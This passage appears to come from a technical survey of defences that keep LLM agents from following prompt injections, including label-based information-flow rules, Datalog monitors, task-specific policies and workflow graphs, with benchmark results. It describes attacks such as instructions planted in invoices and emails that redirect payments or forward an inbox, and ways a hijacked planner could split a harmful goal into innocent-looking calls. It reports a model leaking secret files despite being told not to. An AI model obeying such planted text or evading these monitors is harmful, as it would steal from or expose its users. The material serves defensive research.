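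A fixed plan can still respond to data if it contains branches. Chow and colleagues' web agent, Baya, writes a Python program before it visits the live website. The program can add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to a basket, even though nobody knew beforehand which pair that would be. It can't carry out a request to find an email from the user's boss and follow the instructions in it, because the program would need operations that nobody had specified when Baya wrote it.

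An earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, found that ordinary code could complete 81% of the tasks, that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text, and that no task required a new plan (cited by Chow and colleagues). This is consistent with the large share of data-dependent tasks in AgentDojo's banking setting, because Costa and colleagues count a task as data-dependent if the data determines which calls to make, even when a program could list both possibilities in advance.

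On 581 tasks from a revised version of WebArena, Baya completed 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for a step-by-step agent that could use both the browser and the websites' programming interfaces. In WASP, a security benchmark for web agents, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the other agent. Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds compared with the other agent's 87. Chow and colleagues also had to prepare a documented list of operations for each website by hand, which may account for some of Baya's advantage in completing tasks.

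Baya protects the choice of operations but not the data they use. A seller could still write text that persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit, because this attack does not add an operation to the program. Chow and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope.

Fixed plans also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing argument, and the error report can carry an attacker's text back to the planner. Baya returns only restricted diagnostics when a program needs repair. *Kaer* (2026) limits feedback to a fixed vocabulary of failure causes and repairs the unfinished part of a plan with a fixed set of operations.

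### Agents that keep results between requests

Hiding a result from the planner during one request does little good if the planner reads it during the next. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and save its details on Monday, then to pay it on Tuesday. An attacker has put a false account number and a malicious instruction in the invoice. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction may change the plan. Even if the plan is sound, the payment may go to the attacker's account.

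The SPA system writes one complete plan for each request in a small language. A step can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, choose between branches or repeat other steps. SPA checks the whole plan against its labels and policies before running any of it. If the check fails, SPA rejects the request without asking the planner to try again, so the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes.

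After a plan runs, SPA stores its results with their labels. Later planners receive only a description of each result, including its format, the request that produced it and its meaning, which an earlier planner wrote using trusted inputs. On Tuesday, the planner can tell that an invoice is available and include a step to retrieve it, but it never receives the contents. When SPA retrieves the invoice, it restores Monday's label, so the account number is still untrusted.

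SPA restricts such data more than the tested version of FIDES does. Every argument must be trusted enough for the tool, so a payment tool that requires trusted inputs can't use the account number from the invoice. In SPA, the quarantined model can't make untrusted data trusted, however short its answer is. A step inside a branch also inherits the label of the condition that led to it. If the calendar tool required trusted inputs, SPA therefore couldn't create the event after an untrusted "yes" about a meeting request, whereas a FIDES policy could accept that one bit.

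Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. On AgentDojo, 0.4% of attacks succeeded with fixed plans alone, and none succeeded once the label checks were added. Without an attack, the checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted results to tools requiring trusted inputs. With the checks on, SPA completed only 6.7% of tasks in an optional mode that also hides the installed tools' descriptions in case one is malicious. About three quarters of the runs in that mode failed because SPA couldn't match the tools the planner had made up to real ones.

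To test storage between requests, Girrens and Wang split the same 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, called AgentDojo-MQ. The label checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. AgentDojo counted at least two of the remaining attack successes even though SPA had rejected the plan. With the checks on, later plans retrieved useful data stored by an earlier request 89.9% of the time, so planners could usually recognise what they needed from a description alone.

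The low attack rate is weaker evidence of protection against delayed attacks than it seems. When Girrens and Wang ran a version without label checks, in which later planners received the stored contents, attack success was still only 0.6%. They acknowledge that the benchmark's attack is a weak test of instructions that stay in storage until a later request, because it is designed to redirect an agent as soon as the agent reads a tool result.

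## Testing a proposed action: from allow-lists to data-flow rules

Hiding untrusted text changes which calls a planner proposes, but the monitor still needs a rule for deciding whether each call may run. Some rules use only the call itself. Others also use labels or the dependency graph, so they can lead to different decisions on two calls that look alike.

The two documents from the earlier example show the difference. Ana, Ben and Cy may read document A, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read document B, so only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy work for the company that runs the agent and have example.com addresses, while Dee works for a partner and has a partner.com address.

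### Lists of tools, arguments and domains

An allow-list blocks calls to any tool that isn't on it. This helps when an attack requires a tool that the user's task doesn't need. One of AgentDojo's own defences uses a language model to draw up such a list from the user's request. In tests with GPT-4o, Palumbo and colleagues found that this defence cut attack success from 25.2% to 4.2%, while task completion without an attack fell from 79.0% to 72.4%. But an agent that has to email a summary needs the email tool, and a list that includes this tool lets the agent send any email to anyone.

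The monitor can also check a tool call's arguments. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents Conseca, a system whose policies specify which tools the agent may call and what pattern each argument must match. One sample rule permits an email only if the call's first argument contains the text "alice". Conseca identifies arguments by position, so it relies on the planner to supply them in the right order. The sample rule's pattern is also loose, because it matches every address that contains "alice".

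A company that doesn't want to list every recipient could list domains instead. If its list contains only example.com, the monitor blocks an email to any address at another domain, even if a planted instruction has persuaded the agent to send it. The table compares this rule with a list of allowed tools and with a test of whether every recipient may read the data.

| Email | Tool list | Domain list | Reader test |
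|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of A and B to Ben | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Summary of A and B to Ana | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Summary of A and B to Ben and Ana | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Document B to Dee | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Document A to Dee | Allow | Block | Block |

The domain list wrongly allows the summary to go to Ana, who may not read content from document B, and wrongly blocks document B from going to Dee, who may read it. Adding partner.com would let Dee receive document B, but it would also let her receive document A. No list of domains can give the right result for every email in the table, because Ben and Ana share a domain and only Ben may read the summary.

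Kravchenko and colleagues have a similar test case. A user asks an agent to combine project codes from a human resources file and a finance file, email the result to the chief financial officer and copy the controller. The agent should be able to send it to the chief financial officer but not to the controller, who lacks the necessary permission. Both have addresses at the same company, so a domain list can't distinguish between them.

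### Rules that combine attributes

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses attribute-based access control, in which the verdict on a call depends on properties of the requester, the action and its target. A single rule can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and earlier events in the session. The agent also supplies its role and trust level, so a company could let a customer-support agent email customers while limiting a research agent to emailing colleagues. Besides applying such rules, AgentGuard can have a language model or a person check a call.

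Rules about roles are useful only if an agent can't claim a role it doesn't have. In FORGE, the policy evaluator verifies a certificate, token or key before it accepts the identity attached to a call, and rejects the request if verification fails.

Attributes solve the problem with Ana only if they include each document's list of readers. The summary to Ben and the summary to Ana come from the same agent, use the same tool and go to the same domain, so a rule needs those lists to distinguish them. When the agent combines documents, something also has to combine their lists. Luo and colleagues compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems, but they report no tests of how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

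### Permitted flow

Labels supply the missing information about readers. Kolluri and colleagues write a policy as a set of limits on labels, with one limit for the decision to call the tool and one for each argument. If the decision has label ℓ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the call satisfies the policy when:

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here π_f is the limit on the decision, πᵢ is the limit on argument i, and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". Each label pairs a trust level with a set of permitted readers.

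The condition called permitted flow applies to tools that send data out. For a call send(R, d), which sends data d to the set of recipients R, it sets this limit on the data:

π_d = (⊤, R)

The symbol ⊤ stands for the most restrictive label possible, so as a limit it excludes nothing. The data may therefore have any level of trust. The second part requires S ⊑ R, where S is the set of people who may read the data. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so S ⊑ R means that S contains everyone in R:

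R ⊆ S

For the summary, S is {Ben, Cy}. An email to Ben satisfies the condition, but an email to Ana doesn't. An email to both also fails, because the condition covers every recipient. For document B, S is {Ben, Cy, Dee}, so the agent may send it to Dee even though she works elsewhere.

The verdict depends on the accuracy of both sets. In their tests, Costa and colleagues counted an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. In that case, the monitor would block some emails to people who have already seen the contents. For a message to a group chat, R contains all the participants, so the monitor also needs an accurate list of members.

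Permitted flow doesn't test why the agent is sending the email. If a planted instruction told the agent to send Ben the summary, the call would pass. Costa and colleagues therefore say that this condition can't prevent prompt injection by itself, although it limits the damage by keeping data from people who aren't allowed to read it. It also doesn't protect against harmful actions that disclose nothing, such as deleting a file.

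### Trusted action

The condition called trusted action tests how the decision arose. Kolluri and colleagues set these limits, where T means trusted and x is any argument that the policy requires to be trusted:

π_f = (T, ⊤) and π_x = (T, ⊤)

The ⊤ is now in the position for readers, so the conversation may contain any secrets, but the call fails if the conversation contains untrusted text. Costa and colleagues' formal version requires every argument to be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues let the policy's author choose which arguments must be trusted, such as an email's recipient but not its message.

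The policy's author also has to decide which tools need the condition. Kolluri and colleagues always permit calls they consider inconsequential, require trusted action for consequential ones, and accept either trusted action or permitted flow for tools that send data out. When they tested Prudentia on the web benchmark WASP, they required trusted action for seven of its 12 browser tools, including clicking and typing. They left scrolling, hovering and three other tools unrestricted because they assumed attackers couldn't exploit these tools on the test sites.

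No attack diverted Prudentia in these tests. Attacks diverted the basic agent, which lacked these protections, in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the website and on which of four OpenAI models it used. The condition hardly limited Prudentia's usefulness because the user only asked it to post a comment or upvote a post. It could do both without reading the untrusted text on the page, so its conversation stayed trusted. A task that required the agent to act on a post's content would have been a harder test.

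### Why a tool that sends data may satisfy either condition

Suppose documents A and B are both trusted and the agent has summarised them. The next table shows four emails it might then propose, with the verdict on each under a policy that requires either condition and under one that requires both.

| Email | Permitted flow | Trusted action | Either condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
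| Summary to Ben, with nothing untrusted in the conversation | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Summary to Ana, with nothing untrusted in the conversation | No | Yes | Allow | Block |
| Summary to Ben, after the agent has read an outside web page | Yes | No | Allow | Block |
| Summary to Ana, after the agent has read an outside web page | No | No | Block | Block |

The second and third rows show why the policy accepts either condition. In the second, no outsider could have influenced the decision, so the policy allows the email on the assumption that the user wants Ana to have the summary. Security researchers call the deliberate release of secret data declassification, and they call it robust when an attacker can't cause it. In the third row, an outsider may have influenced the decision, but Ben is allowed to read the summary anyway. A policy that required both conditions would stop the agent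 from emailing even Ben once it had read one outside page. Accepting either condition still blocks the fourth email, because an outsider may have caused the agent to send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues say that a disclosure made in a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". That is a strong assumption, because an agent can choose the wrong recipient by mistake. If the user asked the agent to send the summary to Ben and the model wrote Ana's address, a policy that accepts either condition would allow the email. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can't guarantee safety against such errors.

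A policy that accepts either condition also lets the user override a document's list of readers. In the test case about the controller, the user explicitly asks the agent to send the copy. If the conversation contained only trusted text, this policy would allow the email, which Kravchenko and colleagues want to block. To block it, the policy has to require permitted flow regardless of what the user asks for. A company therefore has to decide whether its staff may share a document beyond its usual readers, because the labels don't specify this.

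### The rule in Datalog

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, with the symbol `:-` meaning "if" and each comma meaning "and". The rule against sending secrets to outsiders under the influence of untrusted text is the last of these five, which use x and y for events:

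```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive. Each uses its own conclusion as a condition, so they can carry a label from one event to the next through any number of steps. A rule that covered only a fixed number of steps could miss a secret that passed through a longer series of messages.

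When the agent proposes the email v6 in the earlier trace, the monitor has five relevant facts. The email is going outside, v3 is untrusted, v5 is sensitive, and v6 depends on both v3 and v5. The policy engine reaches its verdict as follows:

1. Because v3 is untrusted input, v3 is tainted.
2. Because v6 depends on v3, v6 is also tainted.
3. Because v5 is sensitive input, v5 has a secret.
4. Because v6 depends on v5, v6 also has a secret.
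5. Because v6 is an external send, is tainted and has a secret, the engine derives Deny(v6).

The monitor then blocks the email. With a finite set of facts, this process always ends, and the order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the result.

This rule approximates the policy that accepts either condition. An untainted email satisfies trusted action, and an email with no secrets or no outside recipient roughly satisfies permitted flow. The rule denies only emails that fail both conditions. But "outside" and "secret" are cruder than lists of readers. After the agent has read an outside web page, the rule would still let it send the summary to Ana because she is an insider, and would stop it from sending document B to Dee if the company had marked that document sensitive.

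Datalog can also express the finer test. In the following rule, r is a recipient, and `Uses(x, d)` means that email x depends on document d through any number of steps:

```
Deny(x) :- Tainted(x), SendsTo(x, r), Uses(x, d), not MayRead(r, d).
```

The rule denies a tainted email if any recipient lacks permission to read any document used to write it. It blocks the summary to Ana because the summary uses document B, which she may not read. Checking her name against the combined list of readers gives the same result.

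Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing fact can make a rule allow an action it should block, or block one it should allow. If nobody has marked a file as sensitive, the rule about secrets may let its contents leak. If nobody has recorded that Ben may read a document, the rule about readers blocks a tainted email that he should receive.

All these rules test where data came from, but one source can contain both harmless and private facts. Palumbo and colleagues met this problem in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people through different messaging channels. They divided the assistant into separate agents, including one for requests from the user's manager. When the manager asked whether the user was free that week, the agent with access to the user's private messages drafted a reply that mentioned medical appointments and a family dinner.

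FORGE lets a Datalog rule call outside code, so Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that asks a language model whether a reply gives reasons for being unavailable. The rule blocked the first draft and allowed a second that gave only days and times. The researchers acknowledge that the model might miss a private detail in a cleverly worded reply. This rule is therefore less predictable than the five above, but it can make a distinction they can't.

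### When rules disagree or say nothing

Datalog rules can derive `Allow` as well as `Deny`, and both may apply to the same call. Palumbo and colleagues resolve this with an order of precedence called deny-overrides:

| Does a rule deny the call? | Does a rule allow it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Block |
| No | Yes | Allow |
| No | No | Use the default |

Suppose one rule allows any email to example.com and another denies any email whose recipients aren't allowed to read its contents. The summary to Ana matches both rules, and the monitor blocks it because denials override permissions. A company can therefore add a prohibition without finding and rewriting every permission that conflicts with it.

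The default has to suit the rules. The policy that blocked v6 contains only a denial, so it must allow calls by default, or the agent could do nothing. A policy that contains only permissions must block calls by default, or the permissions would have no effect. When a developer adds a tool that no rule mentions, the agent can use it immediately if calls are allowed by default, but somebody has to write a rule for it first if they are blocked.

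The default can also vary by tool. *Environment Steering* (2026) gives an example in which the agent may email only recipients authorised by the user's task, so every email fails if the task authorises nobody. Web visits are restricted to an allow-list if the task names an address, and are unrestricted otherwise. Allowing unrestricted visits makes browsing easier, but the agent can leak data through the web addresses it requests.

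### FORGE's file-and-email test

Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of rule in the test where GPT-4.1-mini leaked top-secret merger plans despite being told never to. Each file had one of four classification levels, from unclassified to top secret. Each recipient had a clearance, and outsiders counted as unclassified.

One policy came from a military secrecy model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973. It lets the agent read only files at or below its own clearance and email only people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. Palumbo and colleagues tried this policy with the agent cleared for top secret and then for secret. The other policy, the Datalog rule about tainted secrets, lets the agent read everything but may stop it from sending an email afterwards.

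| Protection | Successful attacks | Calls blocked during the five attacks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 5 of 5 | None | 5.3 seconds |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for top secret | 0 of 5 | 9 emails | 7.9 seconds |
| Clearance rules, agent cleared for secret | 0 of 5 | 9 requests to list files, 2 emails | 7.6 seconds |
| Rule about tainted secrets | 0 of 5 | 6 emails | 11.1 seconds |

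The policies stopped the theft at different points. When the agent had secret clearance, the monitor blocked its requests to list top-secret files, so it never found the merger plans. In the other two configurations, the agent could read the plans, but the monitor blocked the emails. Part of the extra time came from the model's further attempts after a refusal.

The clearance rules stopped this attack without a dependency graph, so the test doesn't show that one is necessary. The graph's advantage is that rules that use it can permit more actions. Under the clearance rules, an agent cleared for top secret can't email an outsider, even to send a public document, because the rules compare the recipient's clearance with the agent's and ignore the email's contents. The rule about tainted secrets would allow that email.

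The test didn't measure this advantage. Its legitimate task was to summarise an internal quarterly report and email the summary to a colleague with sufficient clearance. The agent completed it in all five trials under every configuration, though with secret clearance it first had to recover from a blocked request to list top-secret files. The email itself broke none of the policies, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat ordinary correspondence with outsiders.

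### Where the address came from

The rule about tainted secrets can also block an email the user requested. Suppose the user tells the agent to read a page on the partner's website and then send document B to Dee's address. If document B is sensitive, the rule denies the email. But the user supplied the address, so the web page can't have redirected the email.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote another policy for FORGE that takes this into account. A value counts as anchored if it comes from the user's request, a record that the system's operator maintains, or another trusted source. When a tainted call would send data out, the policy requires every destination to be anchored. Dee's address passes because the user typed it, while an address that appears only on the web page fails.

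A rule that checks every destination will pass a call that names none, because a statement about every member of an empty list is automatically true. FORGE therefore uses a separate rule to deny a tainted call if the tool has a destination field and the agent leaves it blank. Permitted flow has the same gap, because the empty set is a subset of any set of readers. This would matter with a tool that fills in a default recipient.

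Web requests need another rule because a page's address can contain information from the conversation. FORGE denies a tainted request for an unanchored address unless the user has asked the agent to browse and the address contains no such information.

An anchored address doesn't mean the user wanted the action. For example, the agent might have Dee's address because the user asked it to look up her job title. The policy therefore groups consequential tools by their effects, such as deleting or creating something, and checks whether the user's request calls for that kind of effect.

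Sometimes the correct destination appears only in untrusted data, as when a user asks an agent to pay a bill. FORGE's rule would refuse an account number found only in an outsider's bill. In an example from *Environment Steering*, the account number must appear in a bill that the agent fetched, which stops the agent from inventing one. Because an attacker could have altered the bill, a separate judge inspects it and rejects the payment if the number seems to have been planted. This lets the agent pay genuine bills, but the user could lose money if the judge misses a planted number.

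## Policies that depend on the task and on earlier steps

Tiffany and colleagues compare two requests, one to summarize an inbox and one to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A rule that stays the same for every request can't suit both. The refund needs the tool that sends money, but if the rule also permits that tool during the summary, an instruction planted in an email can make the agent send the user's money to a thief.

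Rules about where data came from don't fully solve this. A rule against paying anyone after reading untrusted text would protect the user who wants a summary. But the agent has to read the transaction history to make the refund, and anyone who pays the user can usually attach a message that appears there. If the bank's tool marks the history as untrusted, the rule blocks the refund as well.

A contextual policy covers one user request instead of all uses of the agent. Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a second language model, the policy generator, writes it from the request and the tool documentation. It does this before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy.

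Tiffany and colleagues defend using one model to restrain another, which may seem circular, by arguing that the generator has the easier job because it translates one request into rules and doesn't have to work through a long task full of untrusted text. The generator can still misread the request, and the code will then enforce the wrong policy.

### Conseca

Conseca, whose argument patterns include the loose match on "alice", was an early design of this kind. Its generator also receives trusted context, meaning information the developer decides an attacker can't tamper with. In the prototype, this included usernames, email addresses and the names of files and folders. When Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails, the generator permits emails from Alice to addresses at work.com with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting emails. It gives a reason for each rule in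 plain English so that a person can check whether the rule matches the reason.

More context allows a tighter policy. If the policy generator has the address of Alice's team, it can limit emails to that address instead of allowing the whole company domain. But an attacker may be able to put instructions in any item added to the context. An email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, and so can a file name if outsiders can choose it.

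*Contextual Agent Security* tested an agent running Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion gave a similar average, 12.2, while one that forbade all changes gave zero. The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This was the intended behaviour, but a test with one planted email provides little evidence of how well Conseca would stop attackers who adapt to the policy.

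Conseca checks each call separately. Sending one email may be harmless, but sending a thousand would flood somebody's inbox, and Conseca has no rule that counts them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by hijacking the planner, which could then predict what the policy allows and split a harmful goal into calls that each look innocent.

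The generator also can't predict what a task will require when the details are in something the agent hasn't read yet. If the user asks the agent to do whatever their manager's email requests, the generator must either guess which tools to permit or permit many of them.

### Progent rewrites the policy along the way

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy during a task as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches.

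In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The table shows how the policy changes after that.

| What the agent reads | Change the model proposes | Effect on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack | Add tools for reading emails, finding the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Expansion |
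| The user's Slack name | Permit Slack posts to that name only | Narrowing |
| Recent emails, one with a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | If the instruction fools the model, add the tool for sending email | Expansion |

Progent doesn't rely on the model to classify its own changes. It uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for every possible value of its variables. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when:

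A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion. For example, replacing Alice with Eve as the only permitted recipient is an expansion because the agent could not previously write to Eve, even though the number of recipients stays the same.

Progent automatically applies policy changes that narrow the set of permitted calls and sends changes that expand it to an approver, which may be a person or a preset rule. Between approvals, the set can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This prevents the model from granting the agent new powers without approval, but it doesn't help the approver decide correctly. For example, Alice's email and the attacker's email both lead to requests for more tools, and the solver classifies both requests as expansions.

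Shi and colleagues tried several approval settings on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The 1.0% is a good result, and it shows that the model seldom added the calls an attacker needed. It isn't evidence for monotonic confinement, because approving every expansion switches that protection off. Refusing all expansions let through slightly fewer attacks. The 0% result depends on a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. Such a reviewer would have few updates to check, since only 6% were expansions. Shi and colleagues also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, since a policy on tool calls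 can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs.

### Sapien's permitted sequences

For the refund, Progent could let a model read the transaction history and then restrict payments to the right person. Sapien's generator writes the restriction before the history is read. Its policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then permits a payment only if the recipient and amount match a payment received in the past week. This policy is stateful, meaning that its decisions depend on earlier calls and their results.

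The history may contain an attacker's text, which may affect whether a particular payment passes but can't change the condition itself. But the condition is only as precise as the request. If two people paid the user last week, the policy permits a refund to either.

Sapien writes the permitted order of calls as a regular expression, a notation that programmers normally use to describe patterns in text. Here the symbols combine tool calls instead of letters:

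```
read_calendar . book_room     read the calendar, then book a room
read_calendar + read_inbox    read one or the other
search_web*                   search any number of times, or not at all
A || B                        do both A and B, mixing their steps freely
```

The last symbol lets the agent interleave the steps of A and B, as long as the steps within each stay in order. If A and B have two steps each, there are six possible orders, and adding a third two-step sequence raises the number to 90. Without this symbol, the generator would have to list every order.

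A policy can also save a call's arguments and result under a variable name. Later parts of the policy can then compare a proposed argument with the saved data using predicates, which are short Python functions that return true or false.

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with the request "Pay my Acme invoice". The policy requires the agent to read the invoice list before paying, fixes the vendor as Acme, and checks the amount against the list with a predicate. Suppose the list contains one Acme invoice, for $400. The table shows an agent making several mistakes before getting it right.

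| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme $400 | Block | The agent hasn't read the invoices |
| Read the list of invoices | Allow | The policy expects this call first |
| Pay Apex $400 | Block | The vendor isn't Acme |
| Pay Acme $4,000 | Block | The amount doesn't match the invoice |
| Pay Acme $400 | Allow | The order, vendor and amount are all correct |

A list of allowed tools would permit all five calls. Adding fixed limits on the arguments would stop the payment to Apex, because the user named the vendor. It wouldn't stop the payment of $4,000, because the right amount isn't in the request. The policy doesn't check whether the invoices in the list are genuine, so if somebody has added a false Acme invoice, it will allow a payment that matches it.

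When the agent repeats a step, Sapien saves all the results. A policy can therefore let the agent read any number of emails but forward an email only if it came from Acme and the agent has read it.

### Following two tasks through the automaton

Sapien enforces a policy by converting it into a finite automaton, a set of states joined by permitted calls. Each state marks how far the agent has got. An ordinary automaton tracks only its current state, but Sapien also keeps the saved data, because two routes to the same state may have saved different results. A configuration is a state paired with saved data, and Sapien keeps every configuration that fits the calls so far.

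Tiffany and colleagues show why with the example of a user who wants an agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accounting department and reply to a question from Bob. For each task, the agent searches the inbox and then acts. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, because the agent might reasonably look for the invoice under "Acme" or "invoice". The monitor therefore can't determine from a search which task it belongs to.

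In the next table, L is the number of steps completed in the invoice task, and R is the number completed in the reply to Bob. The variable `inv` holds the search result for the invoice, and `bob` holds the result for Bob's question.

| Call | Configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0, with nothing saved |
| Search for "Bob" (result c1) | L1, R0, with inv = c1; or L0, R1, with bob = c1 |
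| Search for "Acme" (result c2) | L1, R1, with inv = c1 and bob = c2; or L1, R1, with inv = c2 and bob = c1 |
| Forward email 9 to accounting | L2, R1, with inv = c2 and bob = c1 |
| Reply to email 7 | L2, R2, with inv = c2 and bob = c1 |

1. The search for "Bob" could be the opening step of either task, so Sapien keeps both possibilities.
2. The search for "Acme" completes the other search in each case. Both configurations are now in the same state, but with the results the other way round.
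3. The agent proposes to forward email 9. The predicate requires it to be an Acme invoice from the result saved as `inv`. That holds only if `inv` is c2, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other configuration.
4. The agent proposes a reply to email 7. Sapien checks it against c1, the only result that `bob` can now refer to, and allows it.

If Sapien had assumed at the start that the first search was for the invoice, it would have looked for email 9 in the wrong result and blocked a legitimate call. Even while keeping both possibilities, Sapien would have blocked an attempt to forward Bob's question to accounting, because the predicate would have failed in both configurations.

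The policy depends on the generator's guess about how the work will go. It allows one search per task, so an agent whose first search found nothing could not try again with a different word once it had used up its searches.

Sapien shows the agent the whole policy at the start. A blocked call leaves the configurations unchanged, and Sapien then shows the agent which argument failed and the predicate's code. In tests that assumed a fully hijacked agent, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of AgentDojo's attacks, though writing the policies made each task slower.

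### When the user hands the instructions to someone else

Some requests refer to instructions stored elsewhere. Tiffany and colleagues give the example "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". Nobody can write a tight policy for this request before reading the page, and a loose one would have to permit every tool once the agent had fetched the page.

Sapien's generator instead writes a policy that permits only one call, which fetches that page, and leaves a hole after it. Once the agent has fetched the page, it calls an action to fill the hole. Sapien puts the page's text into an instruction to do the tasks listed there and passes this to the generator, which writes the missing part. If the page lists two tasks, forwarding Acme's invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of some notes, the new part permits forwarding one email and sending one message, each to a fixed recipient.

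The generator therefore reads text from the web, which the rest of the design is meant to prevent. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the policy still reflects what the user wants, because the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page, as if its text had been in the request. An attacker who can edit the list can add a task without needing prompt injection.

They are right that the authority comes from the user, but the user may have unknowingly given it to other people. If Bob shares the page with colleagues, anyone who takes over one colleague's account can add a task that sends Bob's files to a stranger, and the generator will write a rule that permits it. The function in the example also passes the generator everything the agent fetched, not only the list, so that would include a visitor's comment lower down the page. Tiffany and colleagues don't assume that the generator can resist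 prompt injection, and in their security test they treat a hole filled from an attacker's text as permitting every call.

When Alice's email calls for more tools, Progent can ask the user to approve them, which gives the user a chance to notice a task that doesn't belong. Sapien instead treats the original request as approval for whatever the page contains. This saves the user an interruption, but they agree to the tasks before anyone has checked what they are.

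Fixed rules can limit what the user gives away. Progent lets a company set generic policies that apply to every task, and task-specific policies can't override the prohibitions in them. A company could, for example, forbid transfers to new accounts regardless of what is on a user's list. Sapien's separate confirmation step for risky actions could also catch such a transfer.

### PolicyGuide's workflow graph

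A company that handles customer requests usually wants its agent to follow the same procedure every time, so it has less use for a new policy per request. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, convert a company's written policy into a graph once, before the agent goes into service. The graph's nodes are steps, such as a check, a tool call or a reply from the customer, and its edges show which step may come next. For an overdue phone bill, the procedure is:

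1. Check that the bill is overdue.
2. Check the amount due.
3. Send the customer a payment request.
4. Tell the customer to look at their payment requests.
5. Take the payment, but only after the customer accepts the request.
6. Confirm that the bill is marked as paid before telling the customer so.

Each time the customer writes, a separate verifier model reads the conversation and follows the graph to the first step that the agent hasn't completed. It then gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the current position in each open request, so the verifier can return to a request after the customer changes the subject.

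Sapien's automaton also tracks progress, but it blocks an out-of-order call every time the agent proposes it. PolicyGuide removes the first unauthorised call that would change the company's data, and its verifier explains which step is missing. It then stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the explanation and immediately repeats the call will succeed. The verifier may also wrongly judge that a step is complete. As tested, PolicyGuide therefore guides the agent but isn't a true reference monitor.

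It gains influence over steps that involve no tool call. In step 4, the agent only has to send the customer a message. A monitor could block the payment until the customer had accepted, but it couldn't make the agent explain where to find the request. Sapien has the same limit, since it can stop wrong calls but can't make an agent continue. Kang and colleagues prove that a check that runs only on certain actions can't guarantee that an agent follows a procedure correctly if its first mistake can occur in an unchecked step, because blocking a later call doesn't undo that mistake.

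PolicyGuide was tested with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and a task counted as completed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

| Setting | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The difference in retail could be due to chance. Telecom gained the most, and 54.0% of the requirements in its policy depend on the outcome of an earlier step, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies.

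Kang and colleagues tested which parts of the system helped by removing them on a set of 40 telecom tasks. The full system completed 67.5% of the tasks. When the verifier had the policy's original text instead of the graph, completion fell to 35.0%. When the agent had the graph in its instructions but no verifier, it completed 32.5%, only slightly more than the 25.0% it completed with neither. The graph helped little unless a verifier outside the agent used it to track progress. This tracking cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task and made conversations more than five times as long.

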